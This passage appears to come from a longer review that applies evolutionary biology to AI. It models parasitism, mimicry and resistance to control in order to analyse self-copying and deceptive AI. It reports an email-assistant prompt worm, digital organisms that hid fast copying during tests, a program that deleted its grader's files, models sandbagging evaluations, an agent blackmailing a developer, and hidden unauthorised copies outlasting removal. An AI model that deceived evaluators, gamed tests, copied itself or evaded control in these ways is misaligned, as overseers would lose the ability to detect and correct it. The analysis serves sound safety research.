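Here β is the rate at which an infected host infects others, μ the rate at which hosts die of other causes, α the extra death rate due to the parasite, and γ the rate at which hosts recover. The denominator is the rate at which infections end. If harming the host did not increase transmission, the best α for the parasite would be zero. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often both spreads more and does more damage.

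If transmission (β) rises with the square root of harm (α), so that each increase in harm adds less transmission than the last, R₀ is highest when α equals μ + γ. Suppose μ + γ is 2 per cent a day. The most successful strain then kills hosts at a rate of 2 per cent a day, and a strain four times as deadly or a quarter as deadly infects 20 per cent fewer hosts. If β rose in direct proportion to α, a deadlier strain would always have a higher R₀. The trade-off therefore favours intermediate harm only when extra harm brings diminishing gains in transmission. Rabies, which is nearly always fatal once symptoms appear, persists partly because it makes animals bite.

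The best-known test began as pest control in 1950, when Australian scientists released myxoma virus to kill European rabbits. The virus causes only mild disease in its native South American hosts, but at first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected strains from the wild and tested them on laboratory rabbits, whose resistance hadn't changed, so any change in the death rate had to come from the virus. Within a few years, the most common strains killed between 70 and 95 per cent of these rabbits.

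Mosquitoes carry the virus from sores on a sick rabbit's skin. The original strain killed rabbits within two weeks, which left mosquitoes little time to pick it up. The mildest strains produced sores that held less virus and soon healed. Strains of intermediate severity spread to the most new rabbits, as the trade-off predicts.

The rabbits changed as well. In one district, a test strain killed about 90 per cent of previously uninfected rabbits at first, but only about a quarter after seven epidemics. The virus then became more dangerous again, and strains from the 1990s were extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* gives the tendency of viruses to become less lethal as one of several reasons for calm about evolving AI. Myxoma supports this only in part, because even its milder strains killed most of the animals they infected, and the decline in lethality didn't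 last.

### When host and parasite are inherited together

The myxoma virus can kill a rabbit and still persist because it spreads to other rabbits, but a parasite that passes only from parent to offspring depends on its host's reproduction. The number of copies it leaves is the number of offspring its host raises multiplied by the share that inherit it, so any harm to the host's reproduction equally harms its own.

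Messenger, Molineux and Bull tested this in 1999 with a virus that lives in bacteria without killing them. They made the virus alternate between passing to its host's daughter cells and infecting new hosts. When it passed to daughter cells for eight days at a time instead of one, it evolved to slow its hosts' growth less and produced fewer infectious copies.

A parasite that is inherited can still harm some of its hosts. Insects inherit the bacterium *Wolbachia* only from their mothers, and in some species it kills male embryos. Males can't pass it on, and their deaths can leave more food for the sisters that carry it.

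Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, proposes that people and AI could come to reproduce together in this way. Suppose the law required everyone to carry an AI device and parents to copy the contents of their devices onto their children's. Human-AI pairs would differ, some would have more children than others, and the children would inherit both halves. Selection could then act on the pair, and Rainey expects it to align the interests of the two halves and make them more dependent on each other.

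An experiment with bacteria shows how an imposed rule of inheritance can do this. Rainey's colleagues Rogers and McConnell grew red and green strains together in 60 small wells. Every two days they picked 30 wells and used two samples from each to start the next 60. When they picked wells at random, the green strain had taken over every well after 35 rounds, because it grew faster. When they picked the wells closest to an even mix, both strains survived.

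For AI, this depends on the rule being strict. An app can now spread to millions of unrelated people within weeks, and an AI system that spreads this way gains nothing from its users having children. Developers also replace AI systems far faster than parents raise children, so competition between versions could determine which ones spread long before differences in family size had any effect. Rogers and McConnell had to intervene every two days to hold back the faster strain.

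Such inheritance also selects only against harm to the owner's reproduction, so it would favour a device that steered its owner towards a large family and away from every other interest. Rainey worries that governments or religious groups would tamper with what the devices passed on. The later paper adds that humans could end up like mitochondria, the descendants of free-living bacteria that now supply energy inside our cells and have lost most of their genes. Mitochondria are thoroughly aligned with their hosts but don't control them. *Cognition spaces* (2026) suggests that human-AI pairs could become a unit of selection, under pressures that people would find increasingly hard to relate to their own values.

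### How often parasites destroy their hosts

Boudry argues that a feral AI could threaten humanity's existence only if it improved itself so fast that nobody had time to respond. He finds this implausible partly because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction and predators rarely kill off all their prey. Müller and colleagues don't address this point in their published reply.

Infectious disease has rarely contributed to recorded extinctions. Smith, Sax and Lafferty reviewed 833 extinctions of plants and animals since 1500 and reported in 2006 that disease had contributed to fewer than 4 per cent of them.

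Some parasites, however, have probably driven their hosts extinct. The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* attacks the skin of frogs and other amphibians. Scheele and colleagues estimated in 2019 that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 species, 90 of them probably extinct. Lambert and colleagues objected that the evidence for many of these cases was deficient, so the totals are uncertain, but few biologists doubt that the fungus has driven some species extinct. On Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean, a native rat vanished within about a decade of the arrival of black rats around 1900, probably because of a blood parasite the newcomers brought.

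In both cases the parasite did not need the host it destroyed. The chytrid infects hundreds of species, and some, such as the American bullfrog, carry it without much harm, so it can persist in a pond while a more vulnerable frog dies out. The Christmas Island parasite could persist in the black rats. The trade-off between harm and transmission protects only the hosts that a parasite needs in order to spread. The victims had also encountered the parasite only recently and had not had time to evolve resistance.

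The host-parasite pairs that biologists can study today are the ones that lasted. Pairs in which the parasite wiped out its host and died out with it left little trace. In Stringmol, where the experimenters could count every run, 12 of 20 ended in extinction even though the grid gave the replicators some protection. These extinctions show that a parasite can destroy the only host it has, but their rate depends on Stringmol's settings and cannot be used to estimate the rate in nature.

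Boudry concedes one exception among predators. Humans drove several large mammals to extinction in the late Pleistocene, and he attributes this to a uniquely intelligent species meeting large, dumb animals. Feral AIs, he says, would have to compete with benign, domesticated ones. That may be right, but it is a different argument, and it depends on the domesticated systems staying both loyal and strong enough. The hunters could also survive without mammoths because they had other food.

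The same distinction matters in Lo and Zhao's model. If AI systems can't restore themselves after a failure, a shrinking human population leaves them more exposed to the next failure, so their numbers fall and they do less harm. Under the model's assumptions, such AI can't drive human numbers to zero, but this protection disappears once AI can grow without human help. The record of parasites is therefore more reassuring about AI systems that need people than about systems that could run and repair their own machines.

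### What "host" could mean for AI

Most writers use "host" loosely. Müller and colleagues, for example, describe AI systems that copied themselves by exploiting "host vulnerabilities", where the host is a computer on a network. A program that runs there without permission uses the computer's resources, but the computer leaves no offspring and so has no fitness to lose. In biological terms, it is closer to a habitat than to a host. The program harms the computer's owner, who pays for the electricity and gets a slower machine.

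Even so, the trade-off between harm and transmission carries over quite well to computer programs. A program that takes more processor time can make more copies of itself, but the machine's owner is more likely to notice and wipe the machine. If α stands for the rate at which owners wipe machines because of the program, the formula for R₀ applies as before. A program that uses the machine moderately may then leave the most copies. This trade-off does not protect the owner from a program that uses a lot of processor time and still escapes notice.

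A company's account with a cloud provider is a second candidate. An agent that starts extra copies of itself on the account spends the company's money and may push it towards bankruptcy. Companies vary and compete, but as Rainey points out, they don't ordinarily reproduce. Rainey thinks AI could change this. If a portable AI system contained a firm's routines, training and ways of deciding, someone could set that system up elsewhere with new staff, creating something like a daughter firm. Such a firm would have fitness, and an agent that ran up its bills would be a parasite in the full sense. Selection would favour restraint if the agent could spread only through daughter firms, but an agent that could move to other companies' accounts could bankrupt one company and continue in another.

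The definition fits best when the host is another AI agent, because agents already have copies that a parasite could reduce in number. An AI system would save almost nothing by leaving the copying itself to others, since any operating system will duplicate a file on request. It would save much more by using someone else's model, which may fill many gigabytes and need costly processors to run. An agent that consists of a few pages of instructions and calls on such a model is therefore already a short replicator that relies on another's machinery. It is usually not a parasite, because its users pay for the model, and the payments give the model's owner a reason to run more copies of it.

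Text that makes agents pass it on comes closer to being a parasite. An agent might read such text in an email and copy it into the emails it sends, which uses processor time that would otherwise go to its task. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi wrote a text of this kind in 2024 and showed in tests that it could spread between email assistants. Because they designed it, its spread is evidence that such a parasite can work, but not that one would evolve. The text fully meets the definition only if the agents that carry it also leave fewer copies of themselves, for example because managers move compute to agents that get more done. If nobody notices the waste, or if all agents carry the text equally, it spreads without lowering any agent's relative fitness.

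The largest candidate host is human society. *Cognition spaces* takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that human minds are hosts to memes, units of culture such as words and customs that copy themselves from person to person. AI systems that spread by holding people's attention would fit this description. But Rainey notes that societies, unlike beehives, don't leave offspring that resemble them. A society as a whole therefore has no fitness in the required sense. Individual people do have fitness, and Lo and Zhao accordingly measure harm to humans by its effect on population growth.

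Defining a parasite as something that reduces its host's number of surviving offspring makes the word precise, but leaves out most of what people fear. An AI system that took people's jobs, savings or political power would be a parasite under this definition only if those people had fewer surviving children as a result. The human population could hold steady, as the cattle population does, even if people no longer decided anything important.

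## Camouflage, mimicry and deception without intent

Many parasites live off hosts that could get rid of them but don't recognise them. People may likewise keep and copy an AI system because they have misjudged it. Neither the parasite nor the AI system needs to intend to deceive. A signal is functionally deceptive if it spreads because it makes a receiver respond wrongly in a way that benefits the sender, so even an insect or a virus can send one.

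Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come to them. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use this case to illustrate the standard definition in biology, which requires that the signal misinforms, the sender gains and the receiver loses. The philosopher Brian Skyrms measures how much information a signal m carries about a state of the world q by how far it changes the probability of q:

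I(m, q) = log₂(P(q given m)/P(q))

Suppose a male has one chance in eight of finding a mate at a given spot, but one in two if he sees the right flash there. The flash then carries log₂(4), or 2 bits, of information that a mate is present. If the flash comes from a predator, those 2 bits are misinformation, because they make it seem more likely that a mate is present when none is.

A false signal is deception rather than error when the sender gains from the response. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly believes a predator is near misinforms its group, but such mistakes are not why alarm calls spread. Low-ranking capuchins also give false alarms that distract dominant monkeys from food, which is deception. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for AI and doesn't count a language model's made-up facts as deception if the model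 gains nothing from the user's response.

Artiga and Paternotte would drop gain and loss from the definition of deception, since people tell white lies that help the listener. They call a trait deceptive if it misinforms and exists because it misinforms. They found no real case outside human affairs in which deception helped its target or harmed the deceiver, so for most purposes the two definitions cover the same animals. They also object that a camouflaged animal isn't signalling at all, but "signal" here means any feature that affects how another party responds.

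### Camouflage, mimicry and manipulation

Camouflage most often works by background matching, in which an animal's colours and patterns resemble its surroundings, so predators fail to detect it. Few backgrounds are uniform, and theory suggests that the best pattern is the one most likely to occur in an animal-sized patch of the background (Michalis, Scott-Samuel and colleagues, *Optimal background matching camouflage*, 2017). The peppered moth has a pale form and a dark one, and the dark form became common in woods blackened by soot. In unpolluted woodland, pale moths match lichen better than dark moths do and survive at a 21 per cent higher rate (Walton and Stevens, *Avian vision models and field experiments determine the survival value*, 2018).

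A program that used about as much memory and processor time as most others on its machine would be camouflaged in this sense. The same program would stand out on a machine that ran little else, as a dark moth does on lichen.

In mimicry, the victim notices the deceiver but mistakes it for something else. In Batesian mimicry, a harmless species resembles a harmful one, called the model. The resemblance protects the mimic only if predators avoid the model. *A Lizard Predation Experiment Demonstrates Batesian Ant Mimicry in Camponotus lateralis* reports that lizards ate significantly fewer of the harmless ants after experience with the unpalatable model than before.

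Cuckoos use mimicry to get other birds to raise their young. Their eggs resemble those of the host, which often fails to notice the foreign egg in its nest.

Manipulation changes the victim's behaviour without giving it anything to misread. The usual example is the rabies virus, which spreads partly by making animals bite. In *Rabies virus modifies host behaviour through a snake-toxin like region*, Hueffer, Khatri and colleagues (2017) found that part of a protein on the virus's surface resembles snake venom toxins and blocks certain receptors in the brain. When they injected fragments of this protein into the fluid around the brains of mice, the mice moved more. A variant that didn't block the receptors had no such effect. The experiment measured movement rather than biting, and they warn that it's often hard to tell manipulation from ordinary sickness.

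The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research cites rabies as evidence that an organism can manipulate another without being more intelligent than its target. That is true, but the virus acquired this ability through long selection inside mammals, so its success is weak evidence of how soon a simple program might find a comparable weakness in people.

Software can more easily manipulate the procedure that grades it. Lehman and colleagues describe several cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs. One system evolved repairs for faulty software and scored each candidate by comparing its output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring program then gave every candidate a perfect score, so the deletion gave that candidate no fitness advantage over its rivals.

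### What victims lose, and how they respond

A predator that overlooks a camouflaged moth loses one meal, which matters little if other prey is plentiful, whereas a bird that accepts a cuckoo's egg may lose its whole brood. *No evidence of host-specific egg mimicry in Asian koels* reports that such parasitism usually cuts the host's reproduction severely or wipes it out. Hosts are therefore under strong selection to detect the deception.

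*How to evade a coevolving brood parasite* explains that once cuckoos lay convincing eggs, hosts can evolve to get better at telling eggs apart, or to lay eggs that look less like the parasite's and those of other hosts. In *When perfection isn't enough*, Lund, Dixit and colleagues (2023) studied the fork-tailed drongo, a host in Zambia that does both. The African cuckoo's eggs match the drongo's so well that a statistical classifier using measurements of colour and pattern identified the species correctly for only about two eggs in three.

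Lund and colleagues replaced one egg in each of 114 drongo nests with an egg from another drongo, and the birds removed 76. They used these results to work out how different an egg must look before a drongo rejects it, then simulated 1,000 layings by cuckoos. The simulated drongos rejected 93.7 per cent of the eggs. A female drongo lays the same type of egg all her life, but types vary between females from plain white to blotched reddish-brown, so a cuckoo's egg may look just like one drongo's eggs but not match those in the nest where it is laid. If every bird had laid the average egg of its species, the rejection rate would have been only 35.9 per cent. The simulation drew on 28 cuckoo eggs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between them is large.

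People who test AI systems could use the same defence. If every company runs the same public test, a system that happens to behave well on it will pass everywhere. The same pattern of behaviour is much less likely to pass every test if each company has its own private one.

If a female cuckoo lays 20 eggs a year, drongos accept 1.26 of them on average. Most nests fail for other reasons, so only about one of her chicks survives every four years. This is apparently enough, since the species remains fairly common. Deception can therefore persist even when it fails more than nine times in ten, provided each attempt takes few resources. If inspectors catch 94 per cent of evasive programs, the rest may still make enough copies to replace those lost.

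Defences can also harm the defender. In six of the 114 nests, the drongos threw out an egg of their own, and in four of those they kept the foreign one. Similarly, an operator who shuts down every suspicious program will lose some useful ones.

### Why mimics can become too common

Batesian mimicry tends to become less effective as it spreads. Suppose a predator gains 1 from eating a harmless mimic and loses 4 from attacking a harmful model, and can't tell them apart. If a share m of the look-alikes are mimics, an attack brings on average:

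m × 1 − (1 − m) × 4 = 5m − 4

This is positive only if m is above 0.8, meaning that mimics make up more than 80 per cent of the look-alikes. At 50 per cent, the predator loses 1.5 per attack on average, and at 90 per cent it gains 0.5. A hundred models can therefore protect up to 400 mimics. Beyond that, the predator does best to attack everything with that appearance, and the resemblance no longer protects mimics. A more harmful model can protect more mimics. If the predator loses 9 instead of 4 by attacking a model, the threshold rises to 90 per cent, and a hundred models can protect 900 mimics.

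Real predators don't know these shares and have to learn from what they eat. In the experiments in *Birds select for higher mimetic accuracy, but imperfect mimics benefit*, some birds became more willing to attack ants they had learned to avoid after encountering edible spiders that looked like the ants. Mimics can therefore harm their models. *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels* points out that predators may also evolve to tell the two apart, because a signal that too many mimics share is no longer worth relying on.

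Shine, Brown and Goiran (2022), in *Frequency-dependent Batesian mimicry maintains colour polymorphism in a sea snake population*, looked for this effect in the wild by surveying a nearly venomless sea snake in New Caledonia every year for 18 years. About four in five of the snakes are black, and most of the others have bands like those of venomous species in the same bays. When a colour was unusually common one year, fewer new snakes of that colour appeared the next. Shine and colleagues attribute this to mimicry. However, a lower count tends to follow an unusually high one by chance alone, and the black snakes, which aren't thought to mimic anything, showed the same pattern. The researchers also have no direct observations of predators choosing between the colours.

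In the simulation reported in *Optimal-Foraging Predator Favors Commensalistic Batesian Mimicry*, protection depended on how many models there were in a given area, whereas the 80 per cent rule assumes that only the ratio of mimics to models matters. Extra mimics often did the models no harm. Experiments that seemed to show otherwise had usually kept the total number of prey constant, so adding mimics meant removing models. How strongly success limits mimicry therefore varies.

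### When deception by AI would limit itself

The same brake acts on AI systems if people inspect them more as deception becomes more common. Suppose relying on a deceptive system costs 50 times as much as inspecting one, and inspection always reveals deception. Inspecting every system is then worthwhile once more than 2 per cent of them are deceptive. Deceptive systems can spread unhindered until they pass that share, after which people inspect and remove them until it falls again. Inspection therefore limits deception without ending it, and in a population of a million systems, 20,000 could still be deceptive.

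This works only if people find out that they have been deceived. A bird that eats a harmless mimic learns at once that its prey was edible, but a manager who accepts a misleading report may never discover the error. When deception goes undiscovered, people will underestimate how common it is and inspect too little.

Deception may also be too rare for its victims to notice a pattern. When El and Zou rewarded models for persuading simulated customers, the share of sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent in one model and from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent in another. A customer who bought ten products a year would meet such a pitch only once every few years. The company that chose the model would have even less reason to inspect it, because the customers bear the loss.

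Predators encounter mimics repeatedly, so their losses can change their behaviour. But some deceptions need to succeed only once. If a single deception gave an AI system lasting control over its own copying, people would have no chance to respond as the deception became common. Inspection also fails to limit deception if systems behave differently while people are inspecting them. Programs much too simple to understand what an inspection is have evolved to do this.

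### Programs that stopped copying themselves during a test

Charles Ofria, one of the creators of Avida, was studying how digital organisms evolve to cope with high mutation rates. His organisms could speed up their copying by performing certain tasks, but they could also evolve to be less vulnerable to harmful mutations. Ofria wanted to study only the second effect, so he tried to prevent any mutation that made copying faster.

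Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria's system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. According to Lehman and colleagues, copying rates in the main population stayed level at first, as Ofria had intended, and then began to rise.

The test environment gave every organism the same inputs, while inputs in the main environment varied. Mutants evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs. They passed the test because they appeared not to replicate, then copied themselves quickly back in the main population. Ofria's procedure selected only against fast copying during the test, although he had meant to select against fast copying in general.

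He then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms evolved that performed the beneficial tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50 per cent chance of not performing it during the test. If it passed, it and its descendants could benefit from the task for generations, because the system tested them again only when a new mutation occurred. Even a small chance of passing could therefore be enough to establish a fast-copying lineage.

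Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the main population. His system deleted, in real time, any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Because the system measured copying rates in the main population, organisms could no longer gain anything by behaving differently in the test.

This is a very pure form of functional deception. The test decided whether the organisms survived, and their behaviour during it spread because it produced a false result. They only had to respond to inputs that happened to accompany the test, or behave unpredictably. They needed no representation of Ofria or of being tested.

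The case applies to AI systems to the extent that tests differ recognisably from ordinary use. Ofria's remedy is harder to apply. A program can count how many copies an organism makes in the main population, but nobody has a similarly simple way to count how often a deployed AI system misleads people.

### Does a language model have anything at stake?

In Ofria's test, organisms that showed their speed left no copies. Boudry argues that a language model in use has nothing comparable at stake, so its false statements are not deception in the biological sense. A moth whose wing pattern deceives birds does not know what it is doing, he says, but the future frequency of its genes depends on whether the birds are fooled. A deployed model's future copying does not depend on whether it fools a user. Boudry quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who writes that in machine learning "selection operates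 on parameters, architectures, and training procedures", and not on whole systems that have to survive.

Boudry thinks that apparent deception by AI models comes largely from the text they are trained on, which was written by people, who sometimes lie. A model given a story about a rogue AI will continue it with what a rogue AI might say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. Boudry adds that if deception does affect a model's fitness, it seems to reduce it, because AI companies respond by retraining the model.

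*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment that supports some of this caution. The experimenters gave a language model a log and asked whether more than five of its entries recorded a warning. The correct answer was yes, and the model gave yes a much higher probability than no. But language models usually pick words at random, in proportion to these probabilities, so the model could still answer no. A single false answer therefore doesn't show that the model gave that answer the higher probability, let alone that the model would benefit from it.

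Müller and colleagues respond with the argument from leverage described earlier, which doesn't depend on where the deception came from. They cite a press report about an agent that blackmailed a software developer. Boudry answers that they still assume the system has aims of its own.

Müller and colleagues are right that a threat can work whatever produced it. If a model writes a blackmail message only because the story seemed to call for one, the recipient may still give in. Boudry accepts that even the appearance of deception can be worrying, but his objection is about whether selection is producing deception and making it more effective. The success of a threat doesn't settle that. To start an evolutionary process, a system would have to use its leverage to get itself copied, and the copies would have to inherit whatever made the original deceptive. The reply describes this as a possibility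 but gives no example of it happening.

### When misleading an evaluator decides what is kept

Boudry's objection is strongest for conversations with a finished model whose developer never sees the results, and weaker for training and evaluation, where a model's outputs affect which weights the developer keeps. Drexler's remark doesn't rule this out, since the weights are parameters and developers copy them.

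El and Zou's experiment had the kind of feedback that Boudry says is missing, because the audience's choices directly determined what the model learned. For each product, a model wrote two sales pitches, and twenty simulated customers chose between them. The experimenters discarded the less popular pitch and trained the model to produce pitches like the winner. If customers preferred a pitch because it misdescribed the product, the next version of the model would be more likely to write such pitches.

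Misrepresentation increased, but the figures don't show that it won customers over. With this method it rose most, by 57 per cent, in the model Qwen, whose win rate against its untrained version improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When El and Zou trained another model, Llama, to write popular social media posts, it won more often while its disinformation fell from 7.78 to 6.64 per cent of posts. To show that customers selected for deception, one would have to check whether winning pitches misrepresented products more often than losing ones. In the Price equation, this would measure the covariance between misrepresenting a product and being kept.

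The simulated customers were language models, but people responded similarly in one test. El and Zou showed participants pairs of product descriptions by Llama, one written before training and one written after training with a variant of the method that also used the simulated customers' comments. Participants preferred the later description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent. Training on simulated customers had made the model more persuasive to people too, though the result again doesn't show that participants preferred the misleading descriptions.

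Evaluators can also be misled about a whole model when they decide whether to release it. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of an agent that deliberately does badly on a test because it reasons that this will make its release more likely. The paper counts this as complex or tactical deception, and counts camouflage and mimicry as passive deception, which an animal can't switch off. Selection can act even if the model doesn't reason this way. If developers hold back models that score high on a test of dangerous abilities, any heritable quirk that lowers the score without removing the ability will help a model get released.

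Whether testing favours deceptive models depends on which other models the developer could choose. Suppose a developer can choose from 100 versions of a model, all with the same dangerous flaw, and ten of them happen to hide it during tests. The tests catch 80 per cent of the versions that show the flaw and 20 per cent of those that hide it. Eighteen versions that show the flaw and eight that hide it remain, which raises the share that hide it from 10 to 31 per cent. A second, independent round of testing raises it to 64 per cent.

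Now suppose the developer also has 100 versions without the flaw, all of which pass. The versions that hide the flaw start at 5 per cent of the total, rise to 6.3 per cent after one round and fall to 5.8 per cent after two. They do better than versions that show the flaw but worse than versions without it, and would eventually disappear with continued testing. Boudry's claim that retraining selects against deception is therefore right if developers can produce sound versions and the tests catch at least some of the deceptive ones. It is wrong if every available version has the flaw, or if the flaw makes a model so useful that developers choose it over the sound ones. HUN-REN expects such a conflict between usefulness and soundness, arguing from evolutionary biology that selection for intelligence will also make AI systems better at deceiving people.

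All this is breeding, as Boudry could point out, because people still choose what to copy. But breeding can produce deception that the breeder doesn't want, as it did when Ofria was deleting fast mutants. Boudry's objection was that deception requires a stake in future copying, and a version that will be deleted if it fails a test has such a stake.

Deception that arose in this way could outlast the conditions that produced it. The western hog-nosed snake feigns death when its other displays fail to deter a predator. In a zoo this gains the snake nothing, but on Artiga and Paternotte's account the display is still deceptive, because it exists as a result of having misled predators in the past. If training preserved a model's misleading answers because they misled evaluators, those answers would remain deceptive after release, even though no further copying depended on them. Showing this for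 a particular model would require knowing which of its answers the evaluators saw during training, and whether the misleading ones survived more often than the rest.

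## Why incomplete control selects for whatever escapes it

Safety tests that favour model versions with hidden flaws are one case of a problem that can arise whenever people remove some members of a population and miss others. Doctors and farmers have struggled with it since the 1940s, and their experience shows how control fails and how imperfect control can still succeed.

### Resistance to drugs, pesticides and tests

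An antibiotic can make resistance spread without causing any mutations. Suppose a patient carries a billion bacteria, and a hundred of them happen to have a mutation that protects them completely from the drug. If each dose kills 99.9 per cent of the others, the first dose leaves about a million of them, the second about a thousand, and the third about one. The patient now has only about a hundred bacteria, but nearly all of them are resistant. If the immune system doesn't kill them and they multiply, the drug will no longer work. Insecticides select for resistant insects in the same way.

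Organisms can also escape control by going undetected, which is closer to what people fear from AI. Most rapid malaria tests in Africa detect HRP2, a protein that the parasite *Plasmodium falciparum* releases into the blood. Some parasites have lost the gene for it. A person who carries only such parasites can test negative and go untreated, which gives mosquitoes more time to pick up the parasites.

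Feleke, Reichert and colleagues (2021), in *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia*, tested 12,572 people with malaria symptoms at 108 health facilities. They used a second test, for a different protein, to find infections that the HRP2 tests had missed, and then checked samples for the HRP2 gene. They estimated that HRP2 tests would miss 9.7 per cent of *P. falciparum* infections because the parasites lacked the gene, with a range from 1.1 per cent in Gambella to 14.9 per cent in Tigray.

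A single survey can't show change over time, but the parasites' DNA gives some evidence of it. Parasites without the gene were nearly identical along a long stretch of DNA beside the deletion. Sexual reproduction breaks up such stretches over generations, so the deletion had probably spread recently and quickly from one origin. *Genomic Deletion of PfHRP2 and PfHRP3 in Plasmodium falciparum Strains, Ethiopia, 2009* reports that such parasites were circulating before Ethiopia used the tests widely, so the tests did not create the variant.

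Testing doesn't always have this effect. Kenya introduced the tests nationwide in 2012, yet *Low prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum pfhrp2 and pfhrp3 gene deletions* found the deletion in only 0.3 per cent of 350 samples from before and after. *Low Prevalence of Plasmodium falciparum Histidine-Rich Protein 2 and 3 Gene Deletions* reports that parasites without the gene grow less well in laboratory competition. These parasites have also become dominant in some places that made little use of HRP2 tests, so testing can't be the only cause. Models suggest that testing matters most where malaria is rare and most patients are tested. Where malaria is common, people often carry several strains at once, and an ordinary strain can turn the test positive, leading to treatment that also kills the strain with the deletion. In Ethiopia, Feleke and colleagues found a single strain in 88 per cent of the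 infections they could sequence well.

Control that responds only to symptoms may favour organisms that cause fewer of them. *African swine fever control in the context of endemic persistence* (Küker, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2026) describes farms in Vietnam that remove visibly sick pigs instead of whole herds, often without systematic laboratory tests. Küker and colleagues argue that this gives an advantage to strains that cause mild or delayed illness, which remain and spread after the more severe strains are removed with the first sick pigs. They don't measure this advantage. An operator who shut down only the AI systems that caused obvious trouble would be using the same kind of control.

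Müller, Steels and Szathmáry apply this reasoning to AI in *Evolvable AI*. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that imperfect containment of an evolving organism is "bound to undermine its own efficiency", and that unless attempts to control evolvable AI are completely effective, they will select for the ability to evade control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they conclude that human control over the reproduction of AI systems must be "absolute and complete". But as the earlier example of a shrinking population showed, a variant can make up a growing share of a population even while control is wiping it out, so the argument needs a further step to reach that conclusion.

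### A model of removal

Suppose AI systems are copying themselves without permission. In each round, an easily found copy turns into b copies on average, counting itself. A copy of a hidden variant turns into only 0.8 × b, because hiding reduces its copying by 20 per cent. People then search for the copies and remove 50 per cent of the easily found ones but only 10 per cent of the hidden ones. This leaves 0.5 × b copies for each easily found copy and 0.8 × 0.9 × b, or 0.72 × b, for each hidden one.

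| b | Copies left by an easily found copy | Copies left by a hidden copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.8 | both grow |
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.152 | only the hidden variant grows |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.864 | both die out |

The ratio of hidden copies to other copies grows by a factor of 0.72/0.5, or 1.44, in every round, whatever the value of b. If one copy in 10,000 is hidden at the start, hidden copies become the majority in round 26. With b at 2.5, a population of 10,000 grows to about 7.6 million by then, so removal has slowed its growth and changed its make-up but has not contained it.

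When b is 1.2, selection for hiding is equally strong, but the 10,000 copies dwindle to about one after 18 rounds, long before hidden copies would have become the majority.

Müller and his co-authors are therefore right that incomplete control favours escape, provided that some heritable variant can escape without giving up too much reproduction. Control can be imperfect as long as it pushes every variant below replacement, meaning that each copy leaves fewer than one copy per round on average. Here that requires b to be below 1/0.72, or about 1.39.

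Hiding may also slow a variant's copying. If it reduces copying by a fraction h, the variant gains ground only while (1 − h) × 0.9 is greater than 0.5, which requires h to be below about 44 per cent. A variant could also offset removal by copying faster instead of hiding. One that stayed in plain view but copied itself 50 per cent faster would leave 0.75 × b copies, more than the hidden variant if h is above about 17 per cent.

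People can push a population below replacement by removing more copies or by making copying harder. Removing 90 per cent of the easily found copies instead of 50 per cent would not remove any more hidden copies, and the hidden variant's odds would rise by a factor of 7.2 per round instead of 1.44. Making copying harder, for example by restricting access to servers, lowers b for every variant that depends on those servers, including those nobody can find. If b were 1.2, a hidden copy would leave 0.96 copies per round even if people never removed any, as long as hiding still reduced its copying by 20 per cent.

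However, "every variant" includes variants that don't exist yet. If a new one lost only 5 per cent of its copying to hiding and 5 per cent of its copies to removal, it would leave 1.08 copies per round at the same b, so it would grow. A variant that found another source of compute could also raise b. Control therefore needs a safety margin, which may have to be wide if the systems keep improving. "Absolute and complete" is too strong as a condition for success, but it makes more sense as advice to people who can't tell how large a margin they need.

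The model also assumes a closed population, which no new copies enter from outside. Cadotte (2026) proves in *Evolutionary AI Control* that the number of unauthorised copies can grow without limit even if each leaves fewer than one successor on average, because an expanding authorised population may keep producing more. If 100 hidden copies escape from authorised use each round and each leaves an average of 0.864 successors, their number levels off at 100/(1 − 0.864), or about 735. If the number escaping each round keeps growing, the total keeps growing too.

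Cadotte also proves that alternating between two sets of rules can make a population grow even if it would die out under either set alone. For example, suppose that under one set, each copy at company A can start two copies at company B before it stops, while copies at B can start none. The other set reverses the roles of A and B. Under either set alone, the population dies out within two rounds, so testing each set separately would not reveal the growth that occurs when they alternate. If the sets alternate every round, one copy at A becomes two at B, then four at A, and so on.

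### What decides between extinction and resistance

When b is 1.6, easily found copies decline and hidden ones grow. A population of 10,000 copies, one of them hidden, falls to about 70 after 26 rounds, then recovers and passes 10,000 again in round 66. Anyone counting copies during the first 26 rounds would think the campaign was working. Biologists call this evolutionary rescue. A population heading for extinction survives because a heritable variant that can grow under the new conditions spreads in time.

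Chance may still eliminate a variant that starts from a single copy. If the number of copies each one leaves follows a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events, the chance s that its lineage lasts satisfies 1 − s = exp(−1.152 × s), which gives s of about 0.25. If the population starts with ten hidden copies instead of one, the chance that at least one lineage lasts is nearly 95 per cent.

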